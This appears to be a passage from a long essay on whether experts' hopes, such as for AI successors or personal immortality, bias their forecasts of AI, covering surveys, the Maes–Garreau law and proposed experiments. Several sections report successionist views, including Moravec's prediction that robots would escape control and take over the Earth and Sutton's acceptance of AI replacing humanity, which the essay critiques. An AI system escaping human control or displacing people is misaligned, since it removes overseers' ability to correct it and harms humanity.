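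Some better evidence will come in 2030, when more XPT questions resolve. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then say that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9 per cent and the superforecasters at only 1 per cent. If he does, the superforecasters will have seriously misjudged AI's capabilities for the second time, and their low estimates of risk will deserve less weight. The outcome will also bear on the dispute between the cautious experts of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and the heads of AI companies.

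### Wish or ignorance?

A general wish for AI to arrive should make all forecasts too early. The forecasts of Simon, Hinton (on radiologists) and *AI 2027* fit that pattern, as do many of Kurzweil's dates. The XPT's benchmark questions, LEAP's programming question and the revenue forecasts don't. The 2016 ESPAI is especially hard to explain by a wish, because forecasts from the same field were too early for laundry and too late for mathematics. Ignorance explains this more easily. People assume that what is hard for them will be hard for machines, and that what seems easy, such as folding a shirt, will be easy for machines too. Researchers' vanity about mathematics could add to the error, but that would make AI look further away.

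Ignorance also explains the cautious errors about benchmarks. When Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for their low forecasts on Cybench, it found that some had not extended the existing trend and had just said that the test looked hard. Large shifts in opinion over a short time are another sign of ignorance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the ESPAI's date for FAOL moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A long-standing wish explains little of this shift, or of the smaller one in the HLMI date. Researchers were probably unsure of the date in the first place.

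In the XPT, domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters predicted that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may lean towards expecting progress in their own field regardless of the evidence, and AI experts may have been lucky that theirs advanced quickly. Such a lean could come from hope, or from spending their days among people who are trying to make the technology work.

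Forecasts that prove too early don't have to come from hope, either. *AI 2027* was meant as a warning, and its authors would presumably be glad to be wrong. Fear, or the wish to make people act in time, could have made their dates too early. They could also have simply misjudged how fast a new trend would continue.

Kurzweil made the clearest self-serving error in the record when he graded his own forecasts after the outcomes were known. This should worry anyone who relies on forecasters' assessments of their own accuracy. It also suggests that wishes distort judgment most when nobody else is checking, and nobody will be able to check forecasts that AI will replace humans for years.

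Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found a similar pattern in the XPT. Participants who were strongly convinced of the danger from AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that supports their own side when an embarrassing result is less likely. The forecasts could also be extreme only for the distant future without any bias, if these participants think that AI will be harmless until it is very capable and then extremely dangerous. But that doesn't explain why they misjudged other people's opinions. Bias doesn't seem to be confined to the worried side either, since four months of discussion, with money on offer for persuasive arguments, changed the sceptics' low estimates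 about as little as the high ones.

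## Which experts hope for AI successors or for immortality?

The surveys of AI researchers reveal little about hopes for successors or immortality, so the evidence comes from interviews, talks and remembered conversations with a few prominent people. The names that come up repeatedly are the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Richard Sutton, and Google co-founder Larry Page. They differ in both their hopes and their forecasts.

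### Moravec and Kurzweil

In excerpts from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicts that humanity's "artificial progeny" will usurp it and that machines will become as complex as people within the next century. He also regrets that much of what a mind learns in a lifetime dies with the body.

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, estimated that a computer would need to do about a billion calculations a second to match the human retina. Scaling this up to the whole brain, he arrived at the power of a million personal computers of the day. Computing had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and at that rate a personal computer would have the power of a brain in forty years, by about 2034. He allowed about fifty years for robots to surpass people in mind and body, and wrote that humanity would then have produced a "worthy successor" or, from another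 point of view, transformed itself. The arithmetic doesn't depend on his hopes, but a wish could have affected his judgement of how the retina compares with the rest of the brain, or of whether the software would be ready when the hardware was.

Moravec spoke more freely to the science fiction writer Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired. He predicted that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. He expected that robots left unsupervised in space would later evolve beyond anyone's control and take over the Earth, and he did not think humanity would last long after that. These predictions cover all three kinds of displacement, in work, control and existence. Moravec refused to call the outcome a demise. He thought the robots would continue humanity as children do, and would have enough computing power to re-create everyone who had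 ever lived.

Platt wondered which came first, Moravec's wish to become more than human or his proof that it was a good idea. He also asked whether robots were a substitute for the children Moravec could not have after cancer treatment at about 30. Moravec replied that his obsession was much older than the cancer. At four he built a dancing mechanical man with his father's help, and at ten he made a toy robot from scrap metal. These projects support his reply, and they also suggest that his fascination with robots came before his forecast.

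Even so, Moravec's wish does not seem to have determined his forecasts. In the 1970s he thought cheap microcomputers might match humans by the mid-1980s. Around 1978, after a more careful calculation, he decided it would take another twenty years and a supercomputer. By 1995 he had collected 100 data points on the progress of computers and settled on about 2040. His expected wait had grown from roughly ten years to twenty and then to 45. Someone set on an early date would probably have stopped checking sooner. Some of his forecasts were still too optimistic. He expected robots that could repair cars and clean bathrooms by about 2010, but nobody could buy one then.

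Kurzweil's goal is instead to not die at all, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025). In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, he argued that AI will enhance people and not replace them, because people will merge with it. He expects machines to displace human work and upset the labour market so much that everybody will need a stipend, but he does not predict or want humans to give way to another kind of being.

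Kurzweil's plan for staying alive depends on "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine gives people back at least a year of life for every year that passes. In MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he expects it around 2032, first for the people who look after their health most diligently. He expects AI to make this possible by searching through millions of drug targets and treatments much faster than laboratories can. People would still die in accidents or of some infections. ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* also includes the sceptics' reply that the 20th century's gains in life expectancy came largely from preventing early deaths through vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation. Medicine can't repeat those gains in countries where most people already die old.

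Kurzweil, now 78, is counting on medicine that will come late if powerful AI does. He therefore has a stronger personal reason than Moravec to expect AI early, which makes him the obvious person to check for bias. His wrong predictions about technology have mostly been too early, which fits such a bias, but overconfidence alone would produce the same errors.

### Sutton and Page

Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable can be separated from his feelings about it, which he has described to several journalists. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal essay by David Price, in which Sutton compares AIs with children and asks whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who misbehaves. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton said that nothing was sacred about human DNA,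 and that such an outcome would be OK if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

Some retellings omit that "if". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes the remark in full, but the headline fits Sutton badly because he spoke openly and did not say that he hoped for extinction. He had already told the magazine Jacobin that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans" (*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024). He wants to preserve intelligence, in whatever body. This is a form of symbolic immortality, though for humanity as a whole more than for himself.

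Sutton, however, does not expect superintelligence soon. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) covers a lecture in Singapore in which he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good" but said that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create, and agents that design and replicate things without prompting even longer. Several of the researchers who gave their odds of extinction after Jacob Coxon's resignation dread AI and expect superintelligence much sooner. If wanting successors made people predict them early, Sutton's forecast should be among the earliest. He is only one person, but he is the best-known living advocate of AI successors.

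The evidence for Page's view is secondhand. In his book *Life 3.0*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore places the conversation at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, while Slashdot dates it to 2017, the year the book came out. By another account, Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. Even if Tegmark remembers the conversation accurately, people arguing at parties often go further than they would in print. None of these accounts gives a year when Page expected digital minds to take over, so there is no forecast of his to check for bias.

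### The Worthy Successor symposium

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposiums called "Worthy Successor", a phrase Moravec had used earlier. He believes the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. A Wired report, partly reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes one symposium held in 2025 in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge.

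A second took place that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, by invitation only. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) gives the fullest account. Faggella told the audience that humanity is a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could take it further. The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

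Afterwards a couple of dozen people went for drinks on a hotel balcony, and their hopes varied. Some were transhumanists, who want technology to improve the human species and let people live far longer. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that are no longer human. A biologist wanted to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution. He accepted that only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be all right if no humans survived, because he believed the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on text that people wrote.

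The researcher's remark is the clearest statement of symbolic immortality by anyone who builds these systems. To attend, Vox's reporter agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't find out who the researcher is, what he works on, or whether he has ever made a forecast.

### How many people hold this view?

No representative count exists of experts who hold these hopes. The symposium can't provide one because Faggella chose the guests. Vox stresses that they included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as people from think tanks that shape US government policy, but attending doesn't mean they share these hopes, and Carson attended too.

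Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told Price that such sentiments are common in AI researchers' conversations at dinners and parties. He thought that few people believe AI should supplant humanity, "but they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Price calls it a niche position, while Vox says it is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. These accounts agree more on the group's influence than on its size, and all of them depend on whom the observer happened to meet. Lanier is also an outspoken critic of Silicon Valley, so he may be more likely to remember the shocking conversations.

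Some of Vox's evidence for influence concerns a related movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", which the physicist Guillaume Verdon started in 2022. Verdon is clearly a successionist. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But Vox also counts the investor Marc Andreessen, who listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Sam Altman, who posted to Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Neither example shows a wish for humans to disappear. Andreessen may like e/acc because he wants faster growth and fewer rules, and Altman's post reads like a joke between rivals.

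If successionists are as rare as Lanier thinks, their wishes can't have moved the median answer much in surveys of thousands of researchers. But successionists could still have influenced which companies exist, what those companies build and which forecasts the public hears.

### The case for succession and the replies

Successionists' arguments deserve an answer, whatever led people to them. One is that being biological gives a being no special moral status. Moravec put a version of this to a fellow pupil in high school. He imagined replacing the neurons in a person's brain, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same job, until no neurons were left. If the person acted human throughout, at what point did they stop being human? Moravec concluded that nobody could prove that the artificial being at the end was not human.

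Someone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue could answer that the experience faded gradually while the behaviour stayed the same. But even if Moravec is right, his argument shows that a machine can matter as much as a person, which gives no reason to prefer the machine. Wiping out humans would then be as bad as wiping out an equal number of machine minds. The argument also concerns a faithful copy of one brain. A system trained on the writing of millions of people isn't a continuation of any of them, and may experience nothing.

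A different argument follows from Faggella's torch: AI might spread through the universe and have far better experiences than people can imagine, so humans would be selfish to stand in its way. This argument works only if the machines are conscious and have good lives, and if there is some reason humans must make way for them. There may be room for both, since the universe is large and Moravec's own robots do most of their growing in space. Vox's reply, that value is always value *to someone* and that "we're valuable to us", isn't enough because the future minds would be someone too.

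Haste looks particularly hard to defend when the expected values are compared. Suppose a universe full of flourishing machines would be worth a thousand times as much as the best human future, and that building them now has a 1 per cent chance of working and otherwise ends everything. Building them now has an expected value of ten human futures, so it looks better than settling for one. But if a century of careful work would raise the chance to 50 per cent, waiting is worth 500. Successionists should therefore care more about getting the future right the more value they see in it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, responded to Page and Sutton by telling Jacobin that they were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime.

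Landymore also objects that successionists call humanity expendable while giving it an important role in the cosmos as a stepping stone. These claims don't contradict each other, since something can be vital for a while and then unnecessary. His stronger objection is to ask why anyone should accept the cosmic duty at all. Patel's interview shows how Sutton might answer. Sutton bases his pride in designed minds on dividing the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed beings. But a stage isn't better just because it follows another.

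The comparison with children is probably the most persuasive part of the case. Every generation gives way to the next, often to one whose values its grandparents find strange, and few people think this is a tragedy. Moravec says robots would not mean human extinction any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. But he also expected a "swift and painless" takeover, and children don't kill their parents to grow up. Patel accepts the comparison but draws a different lesson from it. Parents don't plan a child's whole life, but they try to raise someone honest who will refuse to do harm, and people could try to do the same with AI.

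Sutton replied that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because replacing humanity voluntarily would take the consent of nearly everyone, and Vox is surely right that the average person would find the idea repugnant. Sutton also says, in Truthdig's critical article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, that people should not resist succession, even though the machines may "displace us from existence". He could reconcile the two statements by saying he hopes to persuade people, but he would still have to decide what happens to those who refuse.

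Moravec also argues on practical grounds that a comet, a disease or a change in the sun will eventually kill off anything like present-day humans. This is a good reason to spread beyond Earth, perhaps with the help of machines, but not to give Earth to them.

People who accept some of these arguments have reasons for their hopes, and having those hopes doesn't prove that their forecasts are biased. The forecasts may even have led to the hopes, because people who become convinced that successors are coming whatever anyone does have a reason to look for something good in it. Moravec compared himself to a mosquito pushing at a rolling boulder. If he came to welcome AI successors because he thought they were unstoppable, his hope can't explain why he thought so.

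Some successionists suspect their opponents of bias in turn. Lanier describes a feeling among AI researchers that people can't be trusted on the subject because a "mind virus" makes them favour humans, and he has heard at conferences that having children makes it worse. Platt, by contrast, suspected that Moravec loved robots because he had no biological children. Neither suspicion helps anyone estimate when machines will be able to do all human work.

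### The resemblance to religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, examined the visions of Moravec and Kurzweil in his 2008 article *Apocalyptic AI*. An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws on it to argue that these stories, like Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, present a period of upheaval as a necessary step towards a new paradise.

Some of these people accept part of the comparison with religion. Moravec, a lapsed Catholic, told Platt that his ideas about resurrection resembled those of early theologians in some ways. Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" and speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

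But a forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy doesn't show whether it is true. Floods appear in scripture, but that doesn't discredit a hydrologist who predicts one from rainfall measurements. The pattern of disaster followed by recovery is so general that it also fits the Second World War and the postwar boom. People who predict catastrophe draw religious comparisons too. Galston (2025), in *AI Doomsayer*, passes on an observation that followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns of catastrophe from AI, meet every Tuesday to read his essays in something "almost like a Bible study". If such parallels counted against forecasts, they would count against both sides, which can't both be wrong about whether AI will end badly.

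Geraci's thesis is more useful for showing which parts of a forecast to check. A person who longs for salvation has a motive to believe that the troubles will end well, and perhaps that nothing can prevent the happy ending, so those claims need their own evidence. Moravec's calculation about the retina supports a date for the hardware, but it gives no evidence for his belief that robots will want to bring back the dead.

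### Other motives and their directions

Experts also have more ordinary motives, which compete with any hopes for successors or immortality. The table shows which way each motive would be expected to push a forecast if nothing counteracted it.

| Motive | Date of highly capable machines | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for AI successors | slightly earlier, if at all | lower, because human extinction may not count as one |
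| Wish never to die | earlier | lower |
| Company revenue and fundraising | earlier | usually lower |
| Importance of one's own field | earlier if one's own methods lead, later if a rival's do | little effect |
| Standing of a safety organisation | earlier | higher, but short of certain |
| Wish for humans to remain unique | later or never | lower |

Critics mention money more than any other motive. Mother Jones (2026) claims that slowing AI would leave "too many trillions on the table" for the industry's leaders, who prefer to imagine the world celebrating them as its saviours. It is hard to check what these people feel, but the financial incentive is real, since investors pay more for a company whose product will be able to do most jobs in five years than for one that needs fifty. Forecasts of danger are harder to interpret, because they make the product sound powerful, which may please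 investors, but also invite regulation. An executive could have reason to promise investors that AI will replace whole departments and to assure legislators that few people will lose their jobs.

Pride in one's own field is easy to overlook as a bias because it can make forecasts either earlier or later. In 1994 Moravec wrote that the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from robotics, his own field, and that conventional AI had so far dealt with about a millionth of the problem. Sutton predicts that people will come to see large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a "momentary fixation". He thinks the future belongs to systems that learn from experience, and he pioneered a way of building them. Both men may have chosen their fields because they already thought them the most promising. But if professional pride influences Sutton, it should make his dates later,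 because the leading systems began as large language models, which he considers a detour. His estimate of several decades is therefore weaker evidence against a succession bias than it first seems, because pride could be offsetting a wish for AI successors.

Safety organisations depend on the danger being serious and fairly near, but also preventable, because donors have no reason to fund work against something nobody can stop. This gives them a motive to forecast a high probability of catastrophe, but one well short of 100 per cent. The people who work there may have joined because they were already worried, in which case the motive would mainly discourage them from changing their minds. Forecasting a near date is also risky for them, because campaigners who wrongly predict a catastrophe in 2027 will find it harder to get a hearing in 2028.

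The wish for humans to remain unique makes "never" an attractive answer for sceptics. It may have influenced Moravec's fellow pupil, who maintained that no machine could ever be truly human. The wish also lowers the estimated risk, because machines that can't match people seem less able to overthrow them. But if someone who treasures what is special about humans becomes convinced that such machines are coming, they have more to fear than a successionist does and could give a very high estimate of the danger.

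Company heads and safety campaigners want very different things from the public, but each group has its own reason to predict that highly capable machines will arrive soon. When both forecast such machines within a few years, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between opponents would normally be.

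## Do experts predict AI within their own lifetimes?

The wish never to die is easier to test for than the other motives, because it can come true only if the technology arrives before the forecaster dies. Forecasters aged 30 and 70 have the same evidence about chips and algorithms, so if the older ones regularly expect AI sooner, something besides the evidence is probably influencing their forecasts. The claim that forecasters do this is called the Maes–Garreau law, and testing it is the most direct published test of whether a hope for immortality shapes AI forecasts.

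### From a conference talk to a law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues seriously expected to escape death by copying their minds into machines. In 1993 she gave a talk at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted such copying and plotted the year each person gave against the year they would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, her former supervisor, who was in the audience, the two years matched for every person. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints his account.

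Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can now check how many people she plotted, or whether a "match" meant within two years or within ten. The text under her name in Ars Electronica's catalogue has a different title, "Building Artificial Creatures".

The journalist Joel Garreau saw the same hope among the people he interviewed for his book *Radical Evolution*. He suggested that once people can imagine any technology as achievable, they tend to expect it within their own lifespan. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine combined the two observations in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, which defines a person's Maes–Garreau point as the latest date a prediction could come true while that person is still alive. Kelly's law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology" fall on or before that date.

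Kelly's law is looser than what Maes reported. Maes reported that her colleagues predicted dates near the end of their own lives, while Kelly's law covers any predicted date before the forecaster's death. Both versions now go by the same name.

Kelly also collected all the predictions he could find of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future unimaginable. The people Maes had noticed expected such an AI to work out uploading almost at once. Assuming that everyone lives to 100, half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly thought this supported the law, but the support looks weak because the other half fell after the predictor's hundredth birthday. Assuming a more ordinary lifespan could only reduce the number that fell within the predictor's lifetime.

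The result depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. For someone born in 1950, Maes's cut-off of 70 years gives 2020, a lifespan of 80 years gives 2030, and Kelly's assumption gives 2050. An analyst free to choose among these can make many different forecasts fit.

### What the law implies about age

Suppose a forecaster of age *a* expects to live to age *L*, and dates AI a fixed margin of *m* years before death. Then

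predicted wait = *L* − *a* − *m*

If experts predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, each extra year of age should shorten the predicted wait by one year, so a graph of wait against age would have a slope of −1. The slope would be zero if age made no difference.

Greta is 30 and Hugo is 70. Both expect to live to 80, and both make their forecast in 2026.

| | Greta's wait (invented) | Hugo's wait (invented) | Slope |
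|---|---|---|---|
| Strict law, with AI five years before death | 45 years (2071) | 5 years (2031) | −1 |
| Age irrelevant | 25 years (2051) | 25 years (2051) | 0 |
| Death acts only as a limit | 25 years (2051) | 5 years (2031) | −0.5 |

If the evidence points to 2051, the strict law requires Greta to predict a date twenty years later, just before her death, and a wish to live forever doesn't explain why she would. The third row is more believable. Greta will be 55 in 2051, so she can hope for immortality and still accept that date. Hugo would be 95, so only he has a reason to predict an earlier date than the evidence supports.

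Real slopes should also be a little shallower than those in the table, because people who have reached 70 can expect to live past 80. If Hugo expects to reach 86, the strict law gives him a wait of 11 years and the slope becomes −0.85.

### Two tests on published predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested the strict version of the law on their database of AI predictions. The misread column that spoiled their comparison of experts with non-experts does not affect this test. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, they calculated the gap between the predicted date and the expected year of death. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years either side of the expected year of death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years centred on that year, nine or ten would have fallen in the same range. Armstrong and Sotala conclude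 that the law is false in their data.

That seems right for the strict law, although their method would have spread out predictions that really were clustered. For example, Armstrong had to decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" gave an end date or a range, in which case he should take the midpoint. That choice moves a prediction by fifteen years, which is more than the width of the window. The test also can't detect the version of the law in which death only sets a latest date for the prediction. Greta's date of 2051 is 25 years before her death, so it would count as evidence against any influence.

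AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* uses a later version of the same data and a method that can detect either version of the law. It reports a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and their predicted waits for AI. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring this one shows that a straight-line relationship with age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation in predicted waits. Older predictors tended to expect AI sooner, but the tendency was too weak for their ages to be useful in guessing their predicted dates.

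A correlation also depends on how much forecasters disagree for other reasons, so this result can't rule out that hopes affect some people's dates. If forecasters' ages had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12 years, for example, and their waits varied for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 30, the correlation would be only about −0.37 even if every forecaster obeyed the strict law. It would be about −0.08 if a fifth of them obeyed it and the rest ignored their age. In a sample of 55, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.25 in either direction. The result is therefore decent evidence that forecasters in general don't follow the law, but almost no evidence about whether a fifth of them do.

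This matters because the law was meant to cover only some predictions. Maes was talking about people who longed for uploading, and Kelly about "favorable" predictions. The database also includes people who dread AI or have no feelings about it, and their predictions dilute any effect.

AI Impacts argues that the law could hold for uploading and fail for human-level AI, because only uploading would directly save people from death. That is plausible, although the people Maes had in mind thought human-level AI would quickly lead to uploading. Her original claim, about people who had predicted uploading, remains untested.

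AI Impacts goes too far in treating the law's failure as evidence that wishful thinking in general does not strongly influence AI predictions. Motives such as the need to attract investors favour an early date whatever the forecaster's age. If such motives made every forecast ten years too early, the forecasts would still show no relationship with age.

### Old predictions from different decades

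The predictors in the database spoke over about sixty years, and this could hide the law or imitate it.

Suppose a man of 35 said in 1965 that AI was twenty years away, as most of his colleagues did. By 2005 he is 75, and the typical estimate in his field has risen to forty years. He desperately wants AI to arrive in his lifetime, so he says twenty. His wish has halved his forecast, but age appears to have no effect in the data because he gave the same figure at 35 and at 75.

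A widely shared date can also look like a tendency to predict AI within one's own lifetime. A commenter on Armstrong and Sotala's paper noticed that experts since the 1970s seem to have kept predicting roughly the same date, around 2040 or 2050. A woman born in 1950 who believes in 2045 because everyone around her does would expect to wait 55 years when she is 40 and 25 years when she is 70. Her expected wait plotted against her age has a slope of exactly −1, even though she has never considered her own death. Kelly lists several unrelated events that people expected around 2040, including the peak of world population, and observes that most baby boomers will be dead by then. He takes this as a sign of the Maes-Garreau law, but it could equally be a round number that a large generation happened to share.

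Published predictions are also a selected sample. Someone who thinks AI is two centuries away has little reason to write an article about it, and an older person who expects to die before AI arrives may lose interest in the subject. Both effects remove late dates from the record, and the second removes them mostly among older people, which again produces the pattern the law describes.

Kelly offers an explanation that doesn't involve wishful thinking. He suggests that the world changes so fast that people can hardly picture life after their death, so they set their forecasts in the part of the future they can imagine. If so, a lifetime is just a convenient unit. Sceptics use it too. In a list of dated predictions published in 2018, Brooks marked some "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", by which he meant after 2049.

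### What surveys add

Surveys avoid the problem of comparing forecasts from different decades, because everyone answers at about the same time. In the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between researchers' forecasts of high-level machine intelligence and their seniority, measured as years since starting a PhD. After allowing for region, gender, citations and the wording of the question, researchers who were one standard deviation more senior predicted a wait about 10 per cent longer, with a margin of error from about 15 per cent shorter to 42 per cent longer.

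If one standard deviation of seniority was about eight years and a typical wait was about forty, the strict law would make the senior group's waits 20 per cent shorter. That is just outside the margin, so the survey is evidence against the strict law for the field as a whole. Like the database, the survey can't rule out an effect among a minority.

Where researchers had been undergraduates mattered far more. Those from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, a gap much larger than any difference in life expectancy. Maes had also guessed that women would feel less need for immortality in silicon, because pregnancy gives them a more concrete way to copy themselves. Women in the survey expected HLMI slightly sooner than men did, but only about one respondent in twenty was a woman, so the difference could easily be chance.

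The average forecast in the 2016 results appears to fit the Maes–Garreau law, but the differences between respondents do not. Respondents had started their PhDs 8.6 years earlier on average. If they began at about 23, they were about 32 and would turn 80 in 2064, three years after their combined forecast of 2061 for HLMI. Under the law, more senior respondents should have given earlier dates, but they did not. The law also cannot explain why the forecast moved 13 years earlier in Grace and colleagues' 2023 results, since life expectancy had not fallen by that much.

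*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares the forecasts of 49 people who were surveyed in 2016 and again in 2019. Under the strict law, their predicted date should have stayed the same, because a person's expected year of death hardly changes in three years. Instead, the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, so its wait grew from 46 years to 57, though with only 49 people the shift was not statistically significant. Moravec's waits also lengthened as he aged.

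Any of these surveys would be weaker evidence if repeated today, because the predicted dates are now so close. In the 2024 round the date for HLMI was 2042, when anyone now under 64 will be under 80. A forecast of 2042 therefore fits Kelly's law for nearly every working researcher, whatever they wish for. Forecasts of nearer milestones are even less useful for this test. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. The public's median date was 2037, which most people can expect to live to see.

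### A better version of the test

A useful survey would need to ask about a technology that many respondents might not expect to live to see, such as the copying of a human mind, alongside the usual question about HLMI. It would also ask the same people their age, how long they expect to live, and whether they would want to extend their lives or upload themselves, all of which earlier tests had to guess or leave out. These questions should come after the forecast, so that thoughts of death don't affect it. AI Impacts already puts its demographic questions at the end.

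The analyst would then compare how the predicted wait for AI changes with age in each group. If hope shapes the forecasts, predicted waits should shorten with age among people who want much longer lives, but not among the rest. If waits change with age in the same way in both groups, Kelly's point about imagination explains the pattern better than hope does. A question about a technology with no bearing on death, such as laundry robots, would show whether older people expect everything sooner.

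Such a survey would have to be large. With the spreads assumed earlier, the slope estimated from 55 predictions is uncertain by about 0.7 in either direction, so a true slope of −0.5 could be indistinguishable from zero. With 400 people who want life extension, the uncertainty falls to about 0.25.

Health may be more informative than age. Suppose two 50-year-old researchers have read the same papers, but one has a bad heart and expects to die at 65, while the other expects to reach 95. The strict law would put their predicted dates for AI thirty years apart. However, people who expect powerful AI soon may also expect it to lengthen their lives, as Kurzweil does, and this would hide the effect. The survey should therefore ask how long they would expect to live with today's medicine, or ask for facts such as whether they smoke and how old their parents were when they died.

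Even a clear result could mislead, because forecasts can change hopes. A 70-year-old who expects uploading in 2090 may say he has no interest in it because he expects to die before then. The remaining older enthusiasts would then be those who predict early dates, even though wishes had not influenced anyone's forecast. Surveying the same people every few years could show whether they lost hope first or changed their forecast first.

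## Which experiments can tell a wish from a forecast?

Suppose a researcher hopes for HLMI and expects it by 2035. The hope may have produced the forecast, or the reverse, as perhaps happened with Moravec, who thought that machine successors were coming whatever he did. Or both may come from something the researcher knows. For example, a mathematician who has watched an AI system repair her best proof has reason to think that such machines will soon be very capable and could do a lot of good. An interview can't distinguish these three cases, because the researcher would give the same answers in each. Experimenters can do better by changing what people want without changing what they know, or by asking a question that knowledge doesn't help answer.

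### What the survey data could show

The 2023 ESPAI looks like the obvious place to start, because nearly everyone who gave a date for HLMI also judged how good or bad it would be for humanity. Grace and colleagues discuss the two sets of answers separately. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used some of the published answers for a different comparison, between researchers' estimates of extinction risk and those of 241 AI models. The middle 90 per cent of researchers' estimates ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, so opinions vary enough to reveal a link with dates if there is one. With about 1,700 people, chance would rarely move a correlation by more than 0.05.

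But the size of the sample doesn't help with interpretation. If hopeful respondents gave earlier dates, all three explanations would still be possible. A zero correlation wouldn't settle much either. If enthusiasts and alarmed researchers both expected HLMI around 2040, while people with no strong feelings expected it around 2070, a straight line through the answers would be flat, even though strong feelings of either kind went with early dates. Anyone who analyses the data should therefore plot the dates against the whole range of opinion before calculating a correlation. Early dates at both extremes would suggest that forecasts depend more on how seriously people take AI than on whether they like it.

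The ESPAI question on the preferred pace of progress comes closer to measuring a wish, but a respondent's forecast could influence the answer. Someone who expects HLMI in 2100 can comfortably ask for faster progress, while someone who expects it in 2028 may want everybody to slow down. Wanting faster progress would then correlate with later forecasts, which could hide a real tendency of enthusiasts to predict early dates.

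As in the proposed age test, forecasts for tasks that nobody longs for, such as folding laundry, can provide a partial check. If the hopeful respondents also give early dates for laundry, they are probably just optimistic about technology. If they give early dates only for HLMI, general optimism can't explain this, but they might still know something about general intelligence that makes them both hopeful and inclined to expect it early.

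### Handing out wishes at random

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, avoided the problem by deciding what his subjects would want. He recruited 145 Oxford students, none of them studying business, finance or economics, and showed them charts that he said were of wheat prices but had adapted from real stock prices. Each chart stopped before day 100, and the students predicted the price on that day, between £4,000 and £16,000. In half the sessions, chosen at random, the students were "Farmers", who would earn more real money if the price on day 100 was high. In the other half they were "Bakers", who had to buy wheat and so earned more if the price was low. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy.

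The two groups saw the same charts and had the same incentive to be accurate, but the Farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average, about 4 per cent of the possible range. That figure excludes 13 students who admitted afterwards that they hadn't always reported their best guess, and including them reduces the gap to £390. Some of these students may have been hedging. A cautious Farmer might deliberately predict a low price to collect the accuracy bonus if the harvest sells badly. Hedging shrinks the gap, so the real difference in belief could be larger than either figure.

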